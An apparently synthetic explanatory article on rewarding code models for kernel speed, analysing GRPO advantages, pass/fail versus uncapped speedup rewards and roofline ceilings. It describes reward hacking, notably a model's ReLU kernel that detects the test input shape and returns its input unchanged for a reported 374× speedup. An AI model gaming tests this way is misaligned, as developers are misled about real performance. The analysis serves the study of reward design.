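# Speed rewards without an upper limit, and whether they push trained models toward degenerate solutions

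## Passing tests and running fast as training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a checking procedure gives it a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-reward outputs become more likely. For models that write code, the reward is usually 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 if it fails any. Some developers also reward speed, so the faster of two passing programs earns more.

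A program earns the full test reward once it passes every test, but a speed reward has no built-in limit, because a faster measured time always earns more. A model trained with a speed reward might therefore run out of useful ways to make programs faster and drift towards useless or cheating programs that still improve the measured time. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from models that write GPU kernels.

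### Kernels and why their speed matters

A kernel is a small program that carries out one computation on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip most AI models run on. AI researchers seldom write kernels themselves. They write in PyTorch, a Python library that calls ready-made kernels for operations such as matrix multiplication. These kernels are often very good at single operations, but a chain of them can waste time, because each one writes its result to the GPU's memory and the next has to read it back. A programmer can avoid these intermediate reads and writes by fusing the chain into one kernel. *KernelBench*, an introductory post by Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, shows a kernel by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that fuses a matrix multiplication, a division, a sum and a scaling, and runs about three times as fast as the PyTorch version.

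Even a 5% speedup saves significant energy and money at the scale of a service like ChatGPT, according to the same post. Good kernels also take a long time to develop. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, give the example of FlashAttention, a fast kernel for the central operation of the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. FlashAttention appeared in 2022, five years after the Transformer, and engineers needed two years from the release of NVIDIA's Hopper chips to adapt it to them. A model that could write and adapt kernels on request would be very valuable.

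### KernelBench and Fast@p

Much of the research uses KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that Ouyang and colleagues built to measure how well language models write kernels. In each task, the model receives a piece of PyTorch code, called the reference, and the exact size and type of its inputs, and must return a replacement that computes the same thing faster. Of the tasks, 100 contain a single operation, 100 contain a short sequence of operations that a programmer could fuse, and 50 contain a whole neural network.

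A test harness, the software that runs and scores the answers, first tries to compile the replacement. It then feeds five sets of random inputs to both programs and compares the outputs. They need not agree to the last digit: Scaling Intelligence Lab set the tolerance at 0.01, which leaves room for different number formats and for different orders of calculation. If the outputs agree, the harness times both programs over repeated runs and computes the speedup:

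speedup = running time of the reference ÷ running time of the new program

A speedup of 2× means half the time, and 0.5× means that the new program is slower than what it replaced.

Ouyang and colleagues introduced Fast@p to compare models. It is the share of tasks on which a model's program is correct and more than p times as fast as the reference. (Some later work counts "p times or more", which makes little difference with measured times.) If a model attempts 100 tasks and 80 of its programs are correct, 40 of those are faster than the reference, and 10 are more than twice as fast, then its Fast@0 is 80%, its Fast@1 is 40% and its Fast@2 is 10%. Fast@1 counts a kernel that is 4× as fast the same as one that is 100× as fast, whereas a few very large speedups can account for most of an average speedup.

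In early 2025 the best models beat PyTorch on fewer than a fifth of the tasks. They have improved a lot since, though how much depends on how speed is measured. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured an average speedup of 1.43× for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 under the standard procedure, using the fastest correct kernel from five attempts per task. The average fell to 0.88× when they added hidden tests and turned on a fast arithmetic mode that PyTorch users can enable with a single line. Systems that search through many attempts do better than a model that answers once. In *CompoundingKernel*, Dumoulin (2026) reports kernels 4.40× faster than the reference baseline across 209 problems of another benchmark, SOL-ExecBench. That system improves its kernels by search, without reward training, and its baseline differs from KernelBench's, so the two sets of figures are not directly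 comparable.

### The training loop

KernelBench began as an exam, but its harness produces a number for every program, and a number is all that reinforcement learning needs. The model in training goes by the name of policy. Given a task x, it assigns a probability to every program y that it might write, and training adjusts its internal parameters, θ, so as to raise the average reward. In the notation of Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, the quantity to maximize is

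J(θ) = E[R(x, y)], with x drawn from the tasks and y from the policy's own programs for x.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, put this into practice for kernels. They trained Kevin, a model based on the open-weight QwQ-32B, on 180 KernelBench tasks. In the simpler version of their set-up, one training step goes as follows:

1. The policy reads the PyTorch reference for a task and writes 16 separate answers.
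2. The harness checks the form of each answer. It gives zero to any that hands the work back to PyTorch's own operations.
3. It compiles and runs the remaining programs and compares their outputs with the reference on random inputs.
4. It times the correct ones and turns the result into a score.
5. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the 16 scores with one another, makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, and the next step begins with the altered policy.

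The update depends only on a program's score, so training reinforces a clever kernel and a trick equally if they score the same. Only programs the policy writes are scored, so training cannot strengthen a trick until the policy has produced it at least once.

Baronio and colleagues let the final model revise its kernels during training. It made 16 parallel attempts at each task, each lasting four rounds, and received the harness's error messages and timings between rounds. Each kernel earned its own score plus a discounted share of the scores in later rounds, so a slow first draft could get credit for a fast kernel it led to. On 100 tasks outside the training set, with 16 attempts of eight rounds per task, the share of tasks with at least one correct kernel rose from 56% to 82%. The average speedup of the best kernels rose from 0.53× to 1.10×, counting tasks without a correct kernel as zero.

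### Two ways to turn a result into a reward

The pass/fail reward, which Li and colleagues describe as the conventional choice for code, is 1 for a program that passes all its tests and 0 for any other. Its known weakness is that every attempt at a hard task may score 0, which leaves the algorithm nothing to compare. Some developers instead reward the fraction of tests passed, but this did not reliably produce better models in Li and colleagues' controlled experiments. Neither reward creates endless pressure to improve, because both saturate at 1, when a program passes all its tests.

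A speed reward replaces the 1 with something that grows with the speedup. Baronio and colleagues used about the simplest formula possible:

score = 0.3 + speedup, if the program is correct
score = 0, if it is not

The 0.3 is a bonus for a correct answer, chosen by experiment. With a bonus of 1, the policy concentrated on correct kernels and explored little for speed, and the reward levelled off and then fell. With no bonus, the reward also levelled off. The speedup term has no cap, so it doubles whenever the measured time halves, however short that time already is.

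Kevin's reward is not unusual. According to *CUDA Agent* (2026), earlier reinforcement learning on CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs, used speedup over a baseline as the reward. The paper argues for a different reward and says the raw speedup ratio is a poor guide to code quality because some operations are much easier to speed up than others. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) first trained their model with a reward of 1 for code that ran correctly and 0 for code that did not, regardless of speed, and then with the speedup ratio as the reward.

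### Proxies and reward hacking

Both rewards are proxies, meaning measurable quantities that are rewarded in place of what the designer wants. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gives the example of passing unit tests as a proxy for working code. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) formalizes this with two reward functions, a proxy reward that the training algorithm maximizes and a ground-truth reward that represents what people want. The premise of training on a proxy is that raising the proxy reward will also raise the ground-truth reward. For a speed reward, the proxy is the ratio of two measured running times on a handful of test inputs, and the goal is a kernel that does the same job in less time when somebody uses it.

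Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term for models that converge on such solutions in training. They converge because training reinforces whatever scores well, including successful cheating.

Zhang and colleagues found a clear example in one KernelBench task, ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The standard test inputs in their study contained no negative numbers. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checks whether its input has the shape used in the test and, if so, returns it unchanged. The outputs matched, and the harness reported a speedup of 374×. Such a program is an exploit, meaning that it scores well through a flaw in the tests or the timing, without doing the task any faster.

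A program can also be useless without exploiting anything. Zhang and colleagues removed three KernelBench tasks because the reference outputs zero for every input. A kernel that only writes zeros solves such a task correctly and very quickly, but has no practical use. The term "degenerate solution" covers any program that scores well but is useless for its intended purpose, whether or not it exploits anything.

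### One task, three programs

Suppose the reference kernel for a task takes 1.00 ms, and no program that really does the computation can finish in less than 0.25 ms on the GPU being used. The legitimate ceiling, the largest speedup such a program can achieve, is then 4×. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* calculates a real minimum of this kind, 0.138 ms for multiplying two large matrices on an NVIDIA H100, and advises that if a kernel beats it "something is wrong". Suppose also that an exploit passes the tests and the harness times it at 0.01 ms.

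| Program | Measured time | Speedup | Pass/fail reward | Speed reward (0.3 + speedup) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kernel that only matches the reference | 1.00 ms | 1× | 1 | 1.3 |
| Fastest kernel that does the task | 0.25 ms | 4× | 1 | 4.3 |
| Exploit | 0.01 ms | 100× | 1 | 100.3 |

The three programs earn the same reward under pass/fail. A policy that cannot yet write a correct kernel would still do best with the exploit, but one that already writes correct kernels gains nothing by switching to it. Under the speed reward, the exploit earns more than 23 times as much as the best possible legitimate kernel, so even a policy that writes correct kernels would gain by switching.

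So the speed reward keeps increasing beyond 4×, where no real solution exists. Training ends up there only if two separate conditions hold, so the last column of the table can't settle the question by itself.

A speed reward without an upper limit does not by itself show that the pressure to write faster programs continues, because GRPO trains on advantages rather than raw rewards. An advantage measures how much better a program did than the others in its group, so a reward of 100.3 need not push the model about 23 times as hard as a reward of 4.3.

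The other condition is that only degenerate solutions can increase the reward further. Above 4× this is true by construction. Below 4×, many legitimate improvements may remain. A policy whose kernels for this task run at 1.1× can more than triple its speedup before it reaches the ceiling, and as long as it keeps finding real improvements, the reward can push it toward those instead of degenerate solutions. If both conditions hold, the result is extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy that tracks the goal over ordinary values stops tracking it at extreme ones.

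An exploit is evidence that an unlimited speed reward pushed the policy toward a degenerate solution only if the policy had already used up the real improvements within its reach. A policy can also find something like the ReLU trick early in training, when nearly all of the legitimate speedup is still available. In that case the problem is reward hacking, and the fix is a better test.

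## Working out how long each reward keeps pushing

"Pressure" can mean two things here. One is how much a program's reward would rise if it ran slightly faster, which depends only on the reward formula. The other is how strongly a training step favours the faster program, which also depends on how the algorithm compares scores. The first can vary widely while the second stays the same. For example, one improvement may raise the reward by 98 points and another by 0.02, yet GRPO may make the same update for both.

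### What a further gain would earn

If the reference runs in time T and the new kernel in time t, the speedup T/t is a convex function of t, so its graph gets steeper as t shrinks. Near any running time t, each millisecond saved adds about T/t² to the reward, so halving the running time quadruples the reward for saving the next microsecond. The table compares the plain speedup reward with a reward equal to the logarithm of the speedup, using the task from the previous section, whose reference takes 1.00 ms.

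| Running time | Speedup | Gain under 0.3 + speedup | Gain under log₂ speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 → 0.90 ms | 1.00× → 1.11× | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 0.35 → 0.25 ms | 2.86× → 4.00× | 1.14 | 0.49 |
| 1.00 → 0.50 ms | 1× → 2× | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 → 0.25 ms | 2× → 4× | 2 | 1 |
| 0.02 → 0.01 ms | 50× → 100× | 50 | 1 |

The first two rows both save 0.10 ms, but the reward for the second is ten times as large. The last row saves a user only 0.01 ms per run, but its reward is 50 times that of the third row, which saves 0.50 ms. A pass/fail reward adds nothing in any of these rows, provided the kernel was already correct.

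The logarithm rewards equal percentage gains equally, so each halving of the running time adds one point, whether the kernel starts at 1× or 50×. It never saturates, since going from 1,000× to 2,000× adds another point. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) uses log₂ speedup to keep extreme results from dominating, and needs a separate cap to stop the reward rising. In *AMDKernelVault*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write kernels for AMD GPUs and squared the logarithm. Their speed term is 0.375 × (log₂ speedup)², so the first doubling adds 0.375 and the second adds 1.125, after which their cap applies.

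Convexity also makes the plain speedup reward favour high-variance policies. For example, one policy's kernels might always run at 2×, while another's run at 1× half the time and at 4× the other half. The second policy has the higher average speedup, 2.5 against 2, but its kernels take longer on average, 0.625 ms against 0.50 ms. Under log₂ speedup the two policies tie. The second policy would still be better for a developer who generates many kernels and keeps only the fastest.

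### How GRPO turns scores into updates

For a group of G programs, GRPO computes each advantage like this:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group are spread. Training makes a program more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so each update raises the probability of some programs and lowers that of others. Baronio and colleagues used this formula for Kevin, and more recent kernel projects such as *MusaCoder* (2026) and *KernelZero* (2026) still use it.

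Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change these advantages, because the mean rises by that amount too. Kevin's 0.3 bonus therefore has no effect in a group of correct kernels. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the advantages either, because the standard deviation is multiplied by that number too. So speedups of 1, 1, 1 and 1.01 produce exactly the same advantages as 100, 100, 100 and 101.

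So the update doesn't get stronger just because a kernel has reached the steep part of the reward curve. It doesn't get weaker either.

Giving speed a small weight, such as a reward of 1 + 0.01 × speedup for correct programs, weakens the speed incentive only while some programs in the group fail. The gap between 0 and 1 is then much larger than any difference in the speed term. Once every program is correct, only speed varies, and the division scales those differences up to full size. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses the same effect in language-model agents, where a bonus can be a small part of the total reward and still dominate the advantage.

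### Pass/fail: the push fades as the policy becomes reliable

With a pass/fail reward, GRPO learns from a group only if some programs pass and others fail. If all of them pass, or all fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Suppose that each program passes with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all G pass is p^G, and the chance that all G fail is (1−p)^G, so

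probability of no signal = p^G + (1−p)^G

| Success probability p | No signal, G = 8 | No signal, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 61% | 37% |
| 50% | 0.8% | less than 0.01% |
| 95% | 66% | 44% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% |

The 6% in the first row is the typical success rate at the start of kernel training, according to Liu and colleagues. A pass/fail reward wastes most groups at that stage because every attempt in them fails, and it wastes most groups near the end of training because every attempt passes.

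Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the size of the update as well. If k of the G programs pass, one GRPO step on the task points from the average failing program towards the average passing one, and its length is proportional to the group's standard deviation, √(k(G−k))/G. Averaged over large groups, this factor is √(p(1−p)). It is 0.50 for a policy that passes half the time, 0.22 at 95% and 0.10 at 99%. (Their derivation covers the first update on a fresh batch and leaves out the penalties and limits discussed at the end of this section.)

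The push therefore continues after the policy first passes the tests, until the policy passes nearly every time. The push fades mainly because failures become rare. When one program out of eight does fail, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and the seven passing ones get +0.38 each.

Bay and Yearick estimated how common silent groups are in practice using another team's published success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on 215,608 maths problems. At G = 8, 44% of the problems would give no signal, and 11% would give none at any group size, because the model had solved them in all 64 attempts or in none. In a simulated training run on 6,000 tasks, the share of silent groups rose towards 100% as the simulated policy mastered the tasks.

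A training method called DAPO changes this by discarding groups in which every program gets the same score and sampling again until it finds a mixed one. That keeps the pass/fail reward active for longer but requires more sampling. At p = 99% and G = 8, DAPO would need about 13 groups on average to find one with a failure. Even then, the reward can only train the policy to avoid the remaining failures, since two correct programs always score the same.

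### Speed: there is nearly always a winner

Measured running times are almost never exactly equal, so a group of correct kernels nearly always has a fastest member. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference in reward. The faster kernel gets +1 and the slower one −1, whether the gap is 0.02 or 98.

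Something similar happens in larger groups. Here are the advantages for four groups of four correct kernels:

| Speedups in the group | Advantages, in the same order |
|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2.02 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 2, 2, 2, 100 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| 1, 2, 3, 100 | −0.60, −0.58, −0.55, +1.73 |

The first two rows are identical because a lone winner's margin cancels out. Suppose that G−1 programs score a, and one scores a + d. The mean is a + d/G, so the winner stands (G−1)d/G above it. The standard deviation works out at d√(G−1)/G. Dividing the first by the second removes d and leaves

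advantage of a lone winner = √(G−1)

The largest advantage any program can get, however extreme its score, is 1.73 for G = 4 and 3.87 for Kevin's groups of 16. Some software divides by G−1 instead of G when it computes the standard deviation, which makes these numbers slightly smaller, but the margin still cancels. In the multi-round version of Kevin, Baronio and colleagues pooled all 64 kernels for a task, which raises the limit to 7.9.

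When the exploit from the previous section is the only winner, it therefore pushes the policy no harder than the best legitimate kernel would in its place. But a 1% gain can push just as hard, whether or not the gain is real.

Because of the division, training no longer simply maximizes the policy's average reward. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the effect as a reweighting, in which each task's update is scaled by a factor that depends on which programs the policy happened to write. Tasks on which the policy's kernels barely differ count for more than the reward formula suggests.

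### A pass mark that keeps moving

The pass/fail calculation also shows how long a speed reward keeps pushing. Suppose a policy writes only two kernels for a task, one at 2.00× and one at 2.02×. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, makes no difference to GRPO, so this is equivalent to a pass/fail reward where only the 2.02× kernel passes. The push is strong while both kernels are common and fades as the faster one takes over, because more groups contain only one kernel and give no signal. The probability of such a group is again p^G + (1−p)^G.

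Then the policy writes a kernel that runs at 2.04×, and the process starts again with a higher threshold. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes continuous rewards in general this way, as a family of pass/fail rewards, one for each possible threshold. A test reward has a single threshold and stops pushing once the policy clears it reliably, while a speed reward without a cap always has a higher threshold to reach.

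The push then continues only if the policy at least occasionally writes a program that scores better than its usual ones. If every kernel it writes runs at the legitimate ceiling and it never finds an exploit, its groups contain nothing better to reinforce, even though the formula would give a large reward for a 100× speedup.

The advantages in each group would still not all be zero, because timing noise would make some runs look faster than others. Four runs of the same kernel might measure 1.99×, 2.00×, 2.00× and 2.01×, which gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. If the noise affects all programs alike, the resulting updates cancel out over many groups. They waste computing time and make training less stable, but they don't push the policy towards degenerate solutions.

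The cancellation is less certain if some programs have noisier scores than others. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) studied models that predict chance events and found that dividing by the standard deviation biased them towards overconfident predictions. Subtracting the mean alone left the updates approximately unbiased. The paper did not test running times, so its result is only a reason to check for a similar bias in kernel training.

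### One extreme score can penalize good kernels

In the last row of the table above, an honest kernel that runs at 3× the reference speed gets an advantage of −0.55, so training makes it less likely. The same kernel gets +0.45 in the row before, where the best kernel runs at 4×. In the last row, the single score of 100 raises the group mean to 26.5, and every score below the mean gets a negative advantage.

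The exploit has also flattened the differences among the legitimate kernels. The kernels at 1× and 3× now get −0.60 and −0.55, so the update barely distinguishes a useless rewrite from a very good one. A single exploit in a group therefore gets reinforced and also leaves the policy little to learn from the other kernels.

Log speedup reduces the damage without removing it. The same group would get −0.90, −0.51, −0.28 and +1.69. That separates 1× from 3× much better, but the 3× kernel still loses probability. (With a cap at 4×, the group would count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the 3× kernel would be back at +0.45.)

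Several recent methods change how rewards are compared and leave the rewards themselves alone. *MC-GRPO* (2026) replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a single extreme value hardly affects. Speedups of 1, 2, 3 and 100 then get advantages of −1.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +97.5. The legitimate 3× kernel is above average again, but the 100× exploit now has an enormous advantage because the formula doesn't limit it. A developer may want this for rare legitimate successes on a hard task, but it is dangerous for a speed reward that can be cheated, unless the advantage has its own limit.

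*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) adds such a limit by combining a robust baseline with a curve that flattens out, so that a program's distance from the baseline can never count for more than a fixed amount. Li and colleagues used a cruder method to train CUDA-L1, clipping every normalized reward at ±1.5. This lowers the winner's reward from +1.73 to +1.5 and leaves the 3× kernel's at −0.55.

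Another option is to use only the order of the scores. *LEAP* (2026) applies rank-based advantages to GPU kernels, though mainly to favour correct answers in fewer rounds. Ranking would turn scores of 1, 2, 3 and 100 into 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the extreme score would no longer obscure the differences between legitimate kernels in the middle. But a lead of 0.02 would count as much as a lead of 98, so the model would still have a reason to pursue tiny gains.

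These repairs have shown modest benefits so far. *AGPO* (2026) tried the median absolute deviation and another robust measure in place of the standard deviation. Training became slightly more stable with pass/fail or heavy-tailed rewards, and hardly changed with smoother ones. A reward that occasionally jumps from 3 to 100 is heavy-tailed, so these measures could help in kernel training.

### Dropping the division

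The simplest change is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues did this when training their AMD kernel models with groups of six or eight programs. A program earned 0.4 for compiling, another 1.0 for correct output and up to 1.5 for speed. Early in training, most programs in a group scored 0 or 0.4. Later, when the training data grouped tasks of similar difficulty, most scored about 1.4. In both situations the standard deviation was often tiny, and dividing by it turned small differences in reward into large, erratic updates. They report that training collapsed with the division and recovered once they removed it.

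Without the division, the update again depends on how much faster the fastest kernel is. With their reward, the fastest kernel in a group with speedups of 2×, 2×, 2× and 2.02× gets an advantage of 0.008. If that kernel instead measures 100×, which their cap reduces to the value of 4×, its advantage is 0.84.

Their evidence is weaker than the word "critical" suggests. They describe what happened in their own training runs but give no benchmark scores for a model trained with the division. They also report that advantages shrank to almost nothing under normalization, which is the opposite symptom. The formula produces such small advantages only when the rewards in a group are practically identical, and in that case subtracting the mean without dividing would also give nearly zero.

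Work outside kernel writing supports their main explanation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as true quality plus noise. The division gives every task's rewards the same spread, so when the true differences in quality are small, it mostly amplifies noise. The paper tested this on open-ended writing, where another model supplies a continuous and rather noisy score. Removing the division raised the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On maths problems with exact pass/fail rewards, the division made little difference. *RAGEN-2* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by proving that the lower bound on the noise in a normalized update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. Kernel timings are more like the noisy writing scores than the exact maths rewards,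 particularly when all the kernels in a group are about equally fast.

One argument for keeping the division is that it strengthens the signal from tasks the policy almost always fails, where a lone success among eight attempts gets an advantage of +2.65. In the simulation by Bay and Yearick, the quarter of tasks that were hardest at the start reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. Another argument is that the division limits how large any advantage can be. Without it, a raw speedup reward gives the winner among 2, 2, 2 and 2.02 an advantage of 0.015, and the winner among 2, 2, 2 and 100 an advantage of 73.5. Tiny gains stop mattering, but a single exploit can outweigh everything else in the batch. Liu and colleagues could drop the division safely because their speed term was already bounded.

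A replacement for the standard deviation has to suit the range of the reward. *TreeRPO* (2025) also argues that the usual division distorts training on continuous rewards, and proposes dividing by μ(1−μ), where μ is the group mean. This is sensible for rewards between 0 and 1. But if the mean speedup is 2, μ(1−μ) equals −2. Dividing by it would reverse the sign of every advantage, and training would reinforce the slowest kernels.

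### Leave-one-out baselines

In ordinary GRPO, each program's own score is part of the mean it has to beat. An unusually good program therefore raises the bar against itself. A leave-one-out baseline compares each program with the mean of the others:

leave-one-out advantage = reward − mean reward of the other programs

For a fixed group size, using a leave-one-out baseline has the same effect as raising the learning rate. Bay and Yearick show that the leave-one-out advantage is always G/(G−1) times the ordinary mean-centred advantage, where G is the group size, so no advantage changes sign. In the group with speedups of 1, 2, 3 and 100, the exploit's advantage rises from 73.5 to 98, and the honest 3× kernel's falls from −23.5 to −31.3.

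Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DR. KERNEL*, argue that the baseline matters more when a model revises its kernels over several rounds. Some attempts run out of space or end early, so later rounds have fewer programs to compare. Using the ordinary mean as the baseline multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of programs left, so the update shrinks by about 6% with 16 programs and by half with two. The leave-one-out baseline removes this shrinkage, so later rounds are not underweighted.

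Both baselines were tested on an eight-billion-parameter model, with 16 attempts per task and up to three rounds per attempt. Neither version divided by the standard deviation. With the ordinary mean, Fast@1 stopped improving after about 200 training steps. With the leave-one-out baseline, it kept improving and was higher in every round. A 6% difference can hardly explain that gap, so either many groups were much smaller than 16 or something else differed between the runs. The choice of baseline cannot make a speed reward saturate, because it changes how much weight a group gets and the fastest program still scores highest.

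### What still limits the push

A speed reward with no cap does not push without limit in practice. Four things hold it back, to very different degrees.

Clipped updates are the weakest of these restraints. Training code compares each token's new probability with its probability when the policy wrote the program (a token is a word or fragment of a word). In Kevin's run, raising a token's probability by more than 28%, or lowering it by more than 20%, brought no further benefit within that batch. The next batch starts from the new probabilities, so clipping slows the policy's change without setting a final limit.

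In theory, a KL penalty does set a limit. It subtracts from the objective an amount, scaled by a coefficient β, that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model before training. If training maximizes average reward minus this penalty, the best possible policy multiplies each program's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(reward/β). Liu and colleagues used β = 0.01. Under their reward, a kernel at 2.02× earns 0.011 more than one at 2×, so training could make it about three times as likely relative to the slower one. A kernel at 4× earns 1.125 more than one at 2×, which allows a factor of more than 10^48. A penalty of this size therefore restrains the pursuit of tiny gains but not large ones, whether these are real or exploits. Dividing by the standard deviation largely removes the restraint on tiny gains too, since it can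 make a gain of 0.011 enter the update at the same size as a gain of 1.125. Baronio and colleagues set β to zero when training Kevin so that the policy could move freely.

When speedups are measured or recorded with limited precision, two programs with slightly different speeds can get the same score, and the reward then doesn't favor the faster one. In CUDA-L1, Li and colleagues rounded speedups to two decimals, always towards 1, so that 1.118 became 1.11 and 0.992 became 1.00. Two kernels measured at 2.001× and 2.009× would both score 2.00. This rounding matters less as kernels get faster, because a step of 0.01 is 1% of a 1× speedup but only 0.01% of a 100× speedup. A coarse clock matters more as kernels get faster. If a timer counted whole microseconds, a kernel measured at 10 microseconds could improve its score only if its measured time fell to 9, which would raise its speedup on the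 1.00 ms task from 100× to 111×.

The strongest limit is usually loss of variety. Training makes the policy's programs more alike, so better ones may stop appearing in its groups. A kernel that the policy writes once in 1,000 attempts appears in only 1.6% of groups of 16. If training also favours safe, ordinary programs, that kernel becomes rarer still and eventually effectively disappears. Some developers loosen the upper clipping limit to slow this loss, as Kevin's developers did by setting it at 28%. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) explains that this gives unlikely tokens more room to become likely before the clipping applies.

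Ramasubramanian and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained models to speed up code. With GRPO, and also with a leave-one-out baseline, the policy ended up copying its input. A copy is always correct but never faster, so a policy that only copies produces no differences in speed to reward. Their method divides the credit for each reward threshold among the programs that exceed it, so a program that scores higher than all the others gets full credit for the thresholds only it exceeds. With this change, the best of 1,024 programs reached an average speedup of 7.7×. However, the method also preserves rare high-scoring programs, some of which could be exploits if the task's test is flawed.

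The reward in Kevin's single-round version also stopped rising, after about 50 steps, even though it had no cap and the training had no KL penalty. Baronio and colleagues attribute this to the model having no chance to fix its kernels. Many kernels that needed only one small fix scored zero, so the policy learned to write safe kernels that were correct but not very fast. In the multi-round version, scored with the same formula, the reward rose steadily until the run ended at step 40.

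## Estimating how much real speedup is left

Endless pressure does little harm while a policy can still respond to it with better kernels. A developer therefore needs to know how far each task is from its legitimate ceiling:

legitimate ceiling = running time of the reference ÷ shortest possible running time

The reference's time is easy to measure. The shortest possible time has to come from a calculation, and most of the uncertainty lies there.

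### The roofline model

A kernel moves data between the GPU's memory and its processors, and it does arithmetic on that data. A GPU can do both at once. In the best case the quicker job finishes while the slower one is still running, so only the slower one counts:

shortest time = the larger of (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ peak arithmetic rate)

Engineers call this the roofline model. Suppose a kernel adds 1 to each of 62.5 million numbers, each four bytes long. It has to read 0.25 GB and write 0.25 GB. On a GPU that moves 2 TB per second, this takes 0.5 GB ÷ 2 TB/s = 0.25 ms. The additions need only 0.003 ms if the GPU can do 20 trillion of them per second. Memory sets the limit, so faster arithmetic can't get the kernel below 0.25 ms. If the reference takes 1.00 ms, the ceiling on speedup is 4×, as in the earlier example.

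Arithmetic usually limits the speed of large matrix multiplications. Multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices takes about 2 × 4096³, or 137 billion, operations, because each number in the result is a sum of 4,096 products. Scaling Intelligence Lab's lower limit of 0.138 ms for an H100 is this count divided by the 990 trillion operations that the chip can do per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format. Reading both inputs once and writing the output once takes only about 0.03 ms.

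Arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved, determines whether compute or memory sets the limit. With these H100 figures, the compute and memory times are equal at about 296 operations per byte. *SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026), which presents an NVIDIA tool that automates such calculations, calls this the ridge point. The addition kernel does one operation for every eight bytes, far below the ridge point, and the matrix product does 1,365 per byte, far above it. Multiplying two n × n BF16 matrices has an intensity of n/3, so memory sets the limit when n is below about 890.

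### Chains of operations

The amount of data a multi-step task moves depends on how the programmer divides the steps into kernels. Huang and colleagues give the example of two small matrix multiplications in a row. As separate kernels, they move 2.03 MB and need at least 1.00 microsecond on an H100. Fused into one kernel, they move 0.99 MB and need at least 0.82 microseconds, and arithmetic is now the limit.

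A fused kernel can therefore legitimately beat the bound for separate kernels. The fused bound, however, overestimates the possible speedup. It assumes that the chip can hold everything it needs to reuse, whereas a real kernel often runs out of on-chip storage and has to read the same data from memory again. When Huang and colleagues allowed for this, the average headroom over plain PyTorch on KernelBench fell by about half, from 4.3× to 1.9× on single-operation tasks and from 21.6× to 10.5× on short chains.

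SOLAR uses a language model to translate the program into a simpler form, then runs both versions to check that their outputs match. Ordinary code then counts the operations and bytes. Asking a model for the bound directly works less well. Claude Opus 4.6 got 83% of 270 KernelBench tasks right but only 38% of the whole-network tasks at Level 3, and 20 of its 46 errors were off by more than a factor of ten.

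### When a better algorithm beats the bound

All these counts start from the reference program, which may do far more work than the task needs. Li and colleagues found an example with CUDA-L1. The reference turned a list of 4,096 numbers into a 4096 × 4096 matrix, with the numbers on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, and multiplied it by a second matrix. Nearly all of the multiplications were by zero. CUDA-L1 replaced this with one line that multiplies each row of the second matrix by the matching number from the list. The new code is correct for every input and ran 64× as fast.

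The table shows two bounds for this task on a GPU that does 20 trillion operations and moves 2 TB of data per second, similar to the A100 that Li and colleagues used.

| What the bound counts | Amount | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in the reference program | 137 billion operations | 6.9 ms |
| Inputs the task needs and outputs it must produce | 134 MB | 0.067 ms |

If the reference ran exactly at its own limit of 6.9 ms, a kernel 64× as fast would take 0.11 ms. The first bound makes that impossible, while the second leaves room for it. (Whether such a kernel earns anything is a separate matter. Kevin's harness would have given it zero, because it uses PyTorch's own multiplication.)

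Smaller savings of this kind are common. DeepSeek's attention layers multiply a chain of four arrays, and the multiplications can be done in five possible orders, which all give the same result in exact arithmetic. Huang and colleagues found that the best order needs less than half the operations of multiplying from left to right.

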